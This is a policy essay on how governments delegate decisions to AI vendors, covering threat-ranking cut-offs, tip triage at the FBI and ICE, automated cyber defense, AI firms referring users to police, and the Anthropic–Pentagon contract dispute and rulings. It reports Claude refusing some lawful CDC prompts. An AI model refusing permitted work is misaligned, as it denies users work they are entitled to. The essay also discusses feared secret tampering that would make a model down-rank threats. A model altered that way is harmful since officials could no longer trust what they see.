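| Listing | Check the file for gaps and contradictions | Accept or reject it, and choose the part of the list |
| Matching | Compare details under fixed rules | Set the rules and resolve doubtful matches |
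| Removal | Find outdated entries and contrary evidence | Decide whether the person stays on the list |

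## Ranking threats for attention

A person on a watchlist has a file that an official accepted, but officials may never have opened a lead ranked near the bottom.

Suppose an intelligence office receives 10,000 leads a week and has enough staff to open 200. Fifty of the leads concern real threats, but nobody knows which. A model ranks all 10,000 and puts 30 of the 50 in the top 200. Staff open those 200 and find the 30, but they miss the other 20, which are among the 9,800 leads nobody opens.

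As with the truck that ranked thirty-first, no official chose to ignore those 20. If one of them leads to an attack, the staff can truthfully say that they worked through everything on their screens.

The ranking is still very useful. A random 200 leads would contain one genuine threat on average, so the model helps the staff find 30 times as many. Reading leads in order of arrival also ranks them, but poorly. People also drop leads. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz might attack a school. An intake worker consulted a supervisor and closed the tip, and the next month Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. But investigators could identify both employees and ask them why the tip was closed.

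### What goes into a ranking

A ranking depends on data, labels, weights and a cut-off. The model will rank a threat badly if the office collects little data about it. The labels mark past cases as genuine or not, and the model learns from them. If staff marked a tip as valuable whenever it led to an arrest, the model learns to predict arrests, and threats that rarely end in one rank low. Choosing the label therefore defines what the office is searching for, even though it looks like a technical task.

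Weights, in this sense, are the importance given to each kind of threat, not the internal numbers that a model learns. Suppose the office multiplies the chance that a lead is genuine by a weight for its type, with an assault counting as 1:

| Lead | Chance it is genuine | Score if a school attack counts 50 | Score if a school attack counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to attack a school | 2% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
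| Threat to assault a neighbour | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The school threat ranks first with a weight of 50 and second with a weight of 10. Data can't show which weight is right, because the choice is a value judgment about how much worse one harm is than another. Once an official has set and published the weight, a contractor or a program can multiply it by 2 percent. The 2 percent is a prediction, which the office can test against later results.

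The cut-off of 200 is partly a budget decision, because the office has the budget to open only 200 leads. Many products combine all this into one learned score and never show the weights separately. An official can still uncover them by testing the model with pairs of leads that differ only in the type of threat.

### Sorting tips and intelligence reports

The FBI received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). The bureau's Threat Intake Processing System scores each one using the text of the tip or a synopsis of the call, and the highest-scoring ones go first in the queue for human review, FedScoop reports.

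In June 2024 an FBI official described a safer arrangement, in which a person assessed each tip before a model checked for anything the person had missed, so a low score couldn't keep a tip from being read. More recently the bureau's director, Kash Patel, wrote that every tip receives a "lead value" to bring the most threatening calls to its examiners, according to Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*. Patel claims the process helped stop a mass shooting at a North Carolina school.

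If examiners reach the end of the queue, ranking tips only delays the low-scoring ones. If they could read only 4,000 of the 4,300 tips each day, the lowest-scoring 300 would keep falling behind newer ones, and the queue would in effect have a cut-off that nobody had set.

The FBI seems to control at least part of its ranking of tips. A Justice Department inventory describes the training data as "agency generated", and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, appears to have reviewed the system. But the score is a probability, so someone at the bureau still has to decide whether a small chance of a school shooting outranks a large chance of an assault. Buying models from outside could make that harder. The Justice Department's inspector general (2024) reported that the FBI named a lack of vendor transparency as a barrier to adopting AI. According to FedScoop, the bureau now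 tries to build tools that can switch between models. This reduces its dependence on any one company, but a new model may rank the same tips differently.

ICE relies more heavily on a vendor. Since May 2025, a language model in a Palantir system has briefly summarized each web tip and recommended a category, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. ICE controls the list of categories and treats some as urgent. It did not train the model on its own data, so how the model interprets a tip depends on the company that built it. The summary is always in English, and if the model misinterprets a threat in another language, an analyst may see a summary that seems routine and not click to translate the original.

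DHS rates this tool, like ELITE, as not high-impact. The department often justifies such ratings by saying that a person makes the decision, but that reason is weak for any tool that influences which cases the person reaches.

Military intelligence may come to rely on similar products. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI cover prototypes for uses that include intelligence and automated decision-making.

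### Directing an operation or giving advice

The reserved functions in the 2011 policy letter include directing intelligence operations and determining federal program priorities, but contractors may advise officials. A threat ranking has something in common with all three activities.

The head of an intelligence office who tells analysts to read cyber reports before reports on arms smuggling is giving direction. A vendor that raises the weight on cyber reports has the same effect on what the analysts read. The entry on intelligence operations and the FAIR Act's phrase "value judgments" are a firmer basis for reserving the weights than the entry on program priorities. The letter groups program priorities with budget requests, so a vendor could argue that the entry covers funding and not the order of a queue.

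For the top 200 leads, the model's output is advice, since staff open each lead and can disagree with its rank. For the other 9,800, it is in effect a decision, because officials never see those leads and so can't override the model. If officials chose the weights and the cut-off and check what falls below it, the vendor is working within limits they set, which the letter permits. If the vendor chose the weights and the cut-off, it decided what the government would ignore, and that should count as a reserved decision.

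The letter also requires employees who rely on contractors' work to ensure that final agency action reflects the "independent conclusions of agency officials". Although nobody can reach an independent conclusion about 9,800 unread leads, officials can reach one about the rule that left them unread.

### Cyber defense at machine speed

The strongest case for letting a vendor's software act alone is cyber defense, because an attack can move faster than anyone can read an alert. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations, at times sending several requests a second. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the FBI launched Countershift a year later, a program against AI-driven attacks that officials call a "whole-of-government effort" to protect critical infrastructure.

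Suppose malicious software is encrypting 1,000 files a minute on an agency's network. If an analyst takes 15 minutes to read the alert and respond, the agency loses 15,000 files, compared with about 170 if software disconnects the infected computer within 10 seconds. Commercial products already work this way. Microsoft's, for example, can isolate a computer or disable a hijacked account without waiting for a person.

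The vendor usually computes the score, and the customer decides what happens at each score. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, scores each request from 1 to 99. Low scores indicate likely bots, and customers write rules about which scores to block. On November 18, 2025, a faulty file reached the machine-learning system that produces the scores. Much of Cloudflare's network failed, and its older software gave every visitor a score of zero. Customers who blocked low scores began blocking real people without changing a setting. A customer who controls only the cut-off has limited control over who is blocked if the vendor can change the scores.

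It is hard to tell how much of this ranking federal agencies delegate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of AI for cybersecurity at DHS, found that the department did not verify whether its public AI inventory described each use correctly.

The legal case for delegation is good. An agency that blocks traffic on its own network isn't using a sovereign power, since any bank does the same. The nearest physical equivalent is building security, which the FAIR Act lists among the routine internal tasks that the definition normally excludes. Delegation also passes the discretion test if officials set the bounds in advance and review the results. An official makes the reserved decision earlier, when turning the system on and limiting what it may do, as with a ship's automatic gun.

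Most blocks, unlike strikes, are easy to reverse. If the software wrongly disconnects an employee's laptop, the employee may lose half an hour of work. But disconnecting a computer that dispatches ambulances can do harm that reconnecting it won't undo. Officials should therefore list the systems that the software may never disconnect. They might also limit it to isolating 50 computers an hour and have each block expire after 30 minutes unless an analyst renews it. The hourly limit would quickly expose a fault like Cloudflare's. An attacker could use up the limit with decoys, so the software should alert a person when it reaches the limit, not just stop isolating computers. Staff can then review the blocks and a sample of the allowed traffic the next day.

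These arguments don't apply to breaking into the attacker's computers. An official has to make that decision, because the attack may be coming through a hospital's hijacked server, and another government may treat the break-in as a hostile act.

### Companies that report their own users

AI companies also sort their own users by how dangerous they seem. At OpenAI, automated systems flag conversations and trained staff review them, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company investigates the most serious cases further and notifies police if it decides that a user meets the test it wrote, "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

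In June 2025 OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account after its systems flagged it, but did not tell the police. Canadian police alleged that Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary said the company had since made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who never mention a target, means and timing, and that under the new criteria it would refer the same account to police.

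OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but did not disclose which agencies received them, how many led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of those details.

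One referral went through the FBI to Brazil, where police arrested a farmer they suspected of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. Police said what they found at his home confirmed everything OpenAI had reported, according to a BBC story republished by InternetUA (2026). The farmer denies intending any harm. He spent 54 days in custody, and prosecutors had not charged him by late September. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages and not ChatGPT's replies, Rijo reports.

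Florida deputies arrested a woman who had allegedly threatened in a Claude chat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, according to *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026). In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic made two such reports about users within six weeks, with no published threshold for either.

The rule on inherently governmental functions doesn't cover these reports, because the company, like anyone who calls the police, is not working for the government when it makes them. The rule applies once the police respond, since the policy letter reserves the direct conduct of criminal investigations for the government. An agent who receives a referral should ask for the whole conversation and judge it independently of the company's score. An agency that asks a company to look for particular kinds of user, however, is using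 the company to select suspects, and a court might treat the company as a government agent bound by the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

Even without such a request, the company's threshold determines which threats the police hear about. For child sexual abuse material, Congress has set the standard. Companies must report what they find, but they don't have to search for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a similar duty to report serious threats of violence, with experts screening them first. It concedes that police visits to people who may have broken no law can escalate into serious harm. Geist (2026) warns that making companies legally responsible for reporting private conversations creates its own risks. A company that fears punishment only for failing to report will probably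 report too much. A legislature could reduce that danger by defining the threshold itself and requiring companies to publish how many of their reports proved unfounded.

### Sampling below the cut-off

An agency has more control over a ranking that it buys or runs itself. A named official can sign a short document that sets the cut-off and the weight for each kind of threat, and the contract can forbid the vendor from changing either without a new signature. After each update, the agency can run last month's leads through the new version and check which have dropped out of the top 200.

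The office also needs to read some of the leads the model rejects. Suppose it hires enough staff to read 50 extra leads a week, picked at random from the 9,800 below the cut-off. Only 20 of those 9,800 are genuine threats, so most weekly samples will contain none. Over a year, though, the staff will read 2,600 leads and can expect to find about five threats. That rate of 0.19 percent implies about 19 missed threats a week, close to the true figure of 20. The estimate is rough, because finding five is consistent with anything from about 6 to 44 missed threats a week.

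A small sample with no threats in it is weak evidence that the ranking works. If staff read 300 rejected leads and find no threats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 300, or 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That would be 98 threats among the 9,800 rejected leads, almost twice as many as the office's leads contain. To rule out more than about 20 threats, staff would have to read about 1,500 rejected leads without finding one.

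Sampling leads just below the cut-off would find more threats. If 12 of the 20 missed threats rank between 201 and 1,000, reading 50 of those 800 leads a week would turn up three threats a month, compared with one every ten weeks from the random sample. But it would never reveal threats the model misjudges completely, such as a new kind of attack that resembles nothing in its training data. The office could take 30 leads from just below the cut-off and 20 from the rest, and weight the results to account for the different sampling rates. Readers shouldn't see the scores, since a low score could influence their judgment.

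Some threats will look harmless even to a careful reader, so the office should also log every lead it drops, with the score, the model version, and the weights and cut-off used that day. After an attack, staff can search the log for earlier warnings and find out whether the model, the weights or a shortage of readers kept anyone from seeing them. Most of the people in the log will have done nothing wrong, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date. Entries should be kept long enough that a tip from June is still there when someone investigates an attack the following February.

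## When the vendor's terms and engineers shape the decision

An intelligence office can set every weight and cut-off in its threat ranking, but the vendor's model may still refuse to do part of the work. Vendors also influence decisions through filters, staff and contract terms. In early 2026 the Department of Defense excluded one of its main AI suppliers because of a dispute over two restrictions in the supplier's usage policy.

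### How a vendor influences a decision

Suppose an analyst asks a language model to map the contacts of a foreign suspect, and the phone records include 300 Americans. The vendor's usage policy may forbid this, but it has no effect if the analyst ignores it and the vendor never finds out.

The model may also refuse a task the contract allows, because of how the vendor trained it. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A filter that runs alongside the model can also block a request, and the vendor can change the filter without retraining the model.

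After a refusal or a block, the analyst knows the map is missing and can draw it by hand. An answer that left out some of the contacts would be worse, because the analyst would assume the map was complete.

A vendor's engineers influence decisions by giving advice. If an engineer recommends hiding contacts with fewer than three calls, and nobody in the office knows enough to object, the recommendation becomes the rule. A company that owns the platform can also influence which models the analyst can use and how easily the office can move its work to another platform. An agency that can't easily leave may have to accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

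### The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic and three competitors signed prototype agreements with the Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's policy for defense users was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits were in place when the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

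In fall 2025 Anthropic and the department began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two of them.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the department's position a general rule on January 9, 2026, in a strategy memo that gave the department 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that the memo also covers technical limits, because it directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

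On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but told Amodei to accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, the department would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from defense work. Alternatively, Hegseth might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

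Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

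### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two statutes.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the defense code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
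| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: exclusion lawful, by 2–1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, the government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but later dropped that argument. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot see the department's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department tests each version before using it. The remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that it would, and noted that many other defense suppliers could do the same.

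The D.C. Circuit gave that fear more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the department will need new versions and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". The majority also held that the statute doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

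On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense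 work.

Neither ruling settles who should set limits on military AI. Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose any vendor it likes, and the D.C. Circuit decided only that the exclusion was within the secretary's powers.

### OpenAI's agreement and the proposed GSA clause

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's announcement. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The deal permits any lawful use. For surveillance and autonomous weapons, it refers to existing laws and department policies, which OpenAI says apply "as they exist today".

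After a public backlash, Altman announced amendments on March 2. OpenAI said defense intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. Under the amended text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could defeat the prohibition. The analyst mapping a foreign suspect's contacts didn't set out to monitor the 300 Americans in the records, but the model would still produce a map of them.

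The two companies' limits differ in an unexpected way:

| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance, consistent with the law |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Existing law and department policy apply |
| Can the vendor see the use? | No | Yes, according to OpenAI |
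| Can it block a live request? | Only through refusals already trained into the model | Yes, with filters it can update |

Anthropic had stricter terms but no way to enforce them once it had delivered the model. The version it supplied for national security included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. OpenAI accepted the department's wording but kept control of its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring that run in its cloud. If the department mainly worried that a vendor might interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement seems riskier. Tillipman takes the opposite view, that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes the risk of being cut off mid-operation. That may be true of the contract terms, but it is less clear for the filters, which OpenAI still controls.

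The General Services Administration (GSA) has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies. Its draft clause, as Tillipman described it in March 2026, would require vendors to allow AI use for any lawful government purpose and prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA might want this because safeguards designed for the public can obstruct legitimate government work, as the CDC's experience shows. But it could be difficult to tell a refusal that reflects company policy from one that reflects a real weakness in the model. If a vendor trains its model not to give drug doses because it often gets them wrong, the refusal reflects both the vendor's policy and the model's weakness.

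### What The Intercept's contract documents show

The Intercept sued for the July 2025 agreements and later amendments, and in September 2026 it published more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle reports that all four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision for two-way data exchange, in addition to the company briefings and tabletop exercises. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance and targeting systems.

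A vendor's engineer working closely with a targeting office can warn it that the model has confused two similar place names before the office relies on the output. But the same engineer may recommend an approach that suits the company's product, and an officer without technical training may not be able to tell. The policy letter's checks on closely associated work are meant for this situation.

The documents don't show how often officials followed the companies' advice, or whether the advice changed any targeting decision. They include one contract, which covers OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent contracts from the other companies.

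### The department's case

Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and Congress can investigate both, but nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. A company that can bar the military from using a tool for something Congress allows is making policy without having to answer for it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

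Limits are also hard to apply under pressure. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed threshold, so an officer with an urgent request might need a lawyer to work out whether surveilling 300 Americans counts. If a platform runs models from four vendors, each with its own definition, the officer also has to know which model each button uses. A limit can also reach the military through a subcontractor's product, whose buyer never negotiated with the model's developer.

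Finally, the military has to trust a product it can't fully inspect. Under Secretary Michael pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the operation to the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it. But a commander could reasonably wonder what the company would do next time. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

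### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's simplest argument is that a seller may decline to sell. The company repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It also said it had never tried to limit the use of Claude case by case.

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons rests mainly on reliability. The company had trained and tested Claude and did not think it could select and attack targets reliably enough without human supervision, given the harm a mistake could cause. Amodei told the department that the limits came from knowing how "these particular models behave", including how they fail. It would be irresponsible for a vendor that knew this to sell the model for that purpose anyway.

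Anthropic argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. Agencies can already buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Until recently, few agencies had the staff to combine millions of people's location, browsing and purchase records into individual profiles. AI makes that feasible, so a practice can be lawful mainly because nobody thought it possible when Congress wrote the rules. An "any lawful use" clause would permit it until Congress or the courts acted. Amodei said that in such cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

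The department answers the last argument by saying that Congress should fix the law if it is out of date. That is right in principle, but it doesn't oblige a company to help in the meantime.

### When a seller's limit becomes a government decision

A limit that a company announces before a sale is an ordinary term of sale. In 2011 the Danish drug maker Lundbeck stopped distributors from supplying one of its sedatives to American prisons that carried out executions. Some states found other suppliers or other drugs. Lundbeck made executions harder but did not decide which prisoners should be executed.

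The policy letter's tests support the same conclusion. Declining to sell isn't an exercise of sovereign power, since any business can do it. A limit the vendor sets in advance also doesn't commit the government to one course of action, as long as officials can still do the work with another model or their own staff.

A vendor comes much closer to making a reserved decision if it judges individual cases. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the two limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if the arrangement was as Michael described it, an executive would have been weighing a particular operation against the company's rules, perhaps while an attack was under way. Allowing exceptions would have made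 the limit more flexible, but it would also have given the company more power over military decisions than a flat prohibition, which gives the vendor no say in particular operations.

Hidden limits are the most serious problem. If developers trained a model to rate some threats lower because they disapproved of a policy, they would change what officials see without the officials knowing that anyone had made a choice. The government said in court that it feared this kind of alteration regardless of what its contract said. That undermines its case for the "any lawful use" clause as a remedy, because a vendor willing to tamper with a model in secret could sign the clause and tamper anyway. Independent testing and disclosure of trained-in refusals would do more to address the risk, and they are as necessary for a compliant vendor as for a difficult one.

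How much weight a vendor's limit deserves also depends on the reason for it. A vendor that warns that its model can't reliably identify combatants is reporting a technical limit, as a crane maker does when it rates a crane for 10 tonnes, and the decision stays with officials. They can test the warning and should need strong evidence before overriding it. A vendor has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow. It may still refuse to take part, but its refusal shouldn't settle the question for anyone else.

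### The cost of leaving

All this assumes that the government can get a suitable model elsewhere. If only one model could do the job in time, a vendor that refused to supply it would in practice be deciding whether the job got done.

The dispute showed roughly how quickly agencies can leave a vendor. Within a week of Trump's order, Claude was no longer available on the Treasury's systems. The Pentagon gave itself about six months. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

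Part of the difference is that contractors had built Claude into other products. Trade associations told the California court that the ban had thrown members' work into disarray and that some might have to redesign what they sold to the government. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, so switching is possible when the model is a replaceable part. Replacing a platform is harder, because an agency that left Maven Smart System would have to reconnect its data and retrain its staff as well as choose a new model.

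Testing adds to the delay of changing models. An intelligence office would need to compare the new model's rankings with the old one's and repeat its seeded-error test, which might take a month. If it skips those checks, it will be free of the old vendor's terms, but it won't know how often its reviewers catch the new model's mistakes.

Buying from several vendors makes each one easier to replace, but it also weakens their ability to insist on safeguards. Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

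### What "any lawful use" gives back to officials

Removing a vendor's limit returns some choices to officials. An officer can now decide whether to go ahead with a request the model used to refuse. But the vendor still trains the model, may still set its thresholds, and may still have engineers in the room. Removing the limit also doesn't give an officer with forty alerts waiting any more time to check each one.

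The clause also removes a check on the government. People under secret surveillance seldom find out, so they rarely go to court, and a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles from outside. That check is unreliable, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and any company may drop a principle when its leaders or finances change. Still, if a program needs a supplier's agreement, officials have to persuade at least one organization that doesn't report to the defense secretary.

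Much depends on who decides what is lawful, and in practice the department interprets the law first. It also wrote some of the rules itself. If it amended Directive 3000.09, for example, a weapon that needs senior review this year might not need it next year. OpenAI's "as they exist today" wording may guard against this, but Tillipman notes that nobody can assess how it would work without seeing the full agreement.

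The department is therefore right that a company should not have the final say over military policy. But removing the company's limits gives the public the final say only if Congress or the courts can find out what the department is doing and stop it.

### Contract terms as public rules

Tillipman calls the current arrangement "regulation by contract" and argues that procurement was never designed for it. A contract binds only the parties who signed it. If OpenAI's agreement forbids a kind of surveillance, the department may still be able to buy the same capability from another company. The Americans in the analyst's phone records aren't parties either, so they usually can't enforce a term meant to protect them.

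They may not know it exists. The public saw the July 2025 agreements only because a news outlet sued. That was 14 months after the companies signed them, and many passages were blacked out. OpenAI published parts of its agreement but didn't say what kind of contract it was, so outsiders can't tell which dispute rules apply.

Contracts are also easy to change. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days, after employees signed an open letter and users left for Claude. That speed was useful, since Congress might have taken years to write the same protection. But the two parties to the contract could weaken the terms just as quickly, and the public might not hear about it.

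Enforcement usually comes too late to prevent the harm. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects to the government's conduct normally has to keep working and claim compensation later. An "other transaction" agreement has only the dispute procedures the parties wrote into it. If the model reaches the military through an integrator, the developer may have to rely on a separate commercial contract with that company. If OpenAI discovered in June that an office had used its model for prohibited surveillance in March, it could end the agreement, but the office would still have three months of profiles.

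Filters can stop a prohibited use as it happens, which is why Tillipman considers OpenAI's safety stack potentially its most meaningful protection. But officials have no time to object before a filter acts, and if it mistakenly blocks a lawful request during an attack, the dispute over who was right will again come months later.

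## Who answers for a wrong decision

A mistaken decision can kill people who have no contract with anyone involved. Suppose that, in a war abroad, a vendor's model gives a building a score of 0.92 as a likely enemy command post because it has antennas on the roof and vans arriving at night. The building is a clinic and the vans are ambulances. An officer looks at the recommendation for 40 seconds and approves a strike that kills 14 people. Investigators later learn that the vendor had lowered the alert threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 in a routine update three weeks before the strike. At the old setting, the officer would not have received an alert about the clinic.

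Military discipline, criminal law, civil suits, the vendor's contract and Congress are five ways to hold someone responsible, but all of them could fail in the clinic case.

### The officer and the commander

The officer's superiors can act fastest, by issuing a reprimand, ending a career with a bad evaluation or sending the case to a court-martial. Military law makes it a crime to neglect a duty through carelessness, so a charge is plausible if the officer skipped a required check of the no-strike list. The charge is much weaker if the procedure allowed 40 seconds per case, because an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts is usually a defense. The commanders who decide whether to bring charges may also have set that pace.

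After the Kunduz hospital strike in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but charged nobody with a crime. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after staff mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Courts-martial can try some contractors who accompany forces in the field, but they could not try a vendor's engineer who changed a model's threshold from an office in California.

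Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit, but only if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. In 1946 the Supreme Court refused to stop the execution of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom an American military commission had convicted on this basis.

The doctrine is hard to apply to the clinic case. It requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and an officer who sincerely believed the building was a command post may not have committed one. The model doesn't count as a subordinate, because it has no legal duties to breach. A prosecutor might instead accuse the commander of recklessness, if the commander had seen test results showing that the model confused clinics with command posts. That charge would fail if nobody had run the tests, and lawyers disagree about whether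 recklessness is enough for a war crime.

### Suing the government

The families can sue the United States only where Congress has agreed to it. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress accepted suits over federal employees' negligence but kept several exceptions. Three of them matter here:

- The discretionary-function exception covers choices that involve policy judgment, even bad ones. The decision to buy the model and accept its known error rate would probably qualify.
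- The combatant-activities exception covers claims that arise from the military's combat activities in time of war.
- The foreign-country exception covers any claim that arises abroad.

Any one of these could end the case. Suing the officer personally wouldn't help, because federal law generally substitutes the government as the defendant when an employee was negligent on the job.

Courts are also reluctant to review targeting. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owner denied the links and sued. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 without deciding who was right, because it considered the choice of target a political question.

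The military may offer the families money anyway. A 2019 law let the Department of Defense spend up to $3 million a year on payments for civilian harm. The payments are voluntary and are not an admission of fault, so a family that receives one may still not learn what went wrong.

### Suing the vendor

A vendor doesn't share the government's immunity, but it has defenses of its own. One is the government contractor defense, from Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, a design the government's contract had required. The Supreme Court held that a supplier isn't liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

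The defense generally fails if the government bought a stock model or its specifications didn't address the defect. This is a problem for a company that sold its AI as a commercial product. Because of how the AI was sold, the agency didn't have to make a written determination about reserved work, but it is also less likely that any official approved a specification for distinguishing clinics from command posts.

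A second defense comes from Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction (1940), in which a contractor building dikes for the government washed away part of a family's land. The contractor wasn't liable, because the government had lawfully authorized and directed the work. Companies later called this protection "derivative immunity" and argued it should spare them a trial.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026). GEO runs an immigration detention center in Colorado. Detainees had to clean its common areas without pay, and those who refused faced up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. GEO said the government had authorized the policy, but a trial judge found no instruction in the contract to adopt one. The Court held that Yearsley is a defense to liability and that sovereign immunity belongs to the government alone. A contractor that loses on this defense before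 trial must therefore wait until the end of the case to appeal. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, the United States supported the detainees against its own contractor.

The ruling makes it harder for an AI vendor to delay a trial. It also makes the contract's wording more important, because a clause that merely requires "target recognition" doesn't direct the vendor to lower a threshold.

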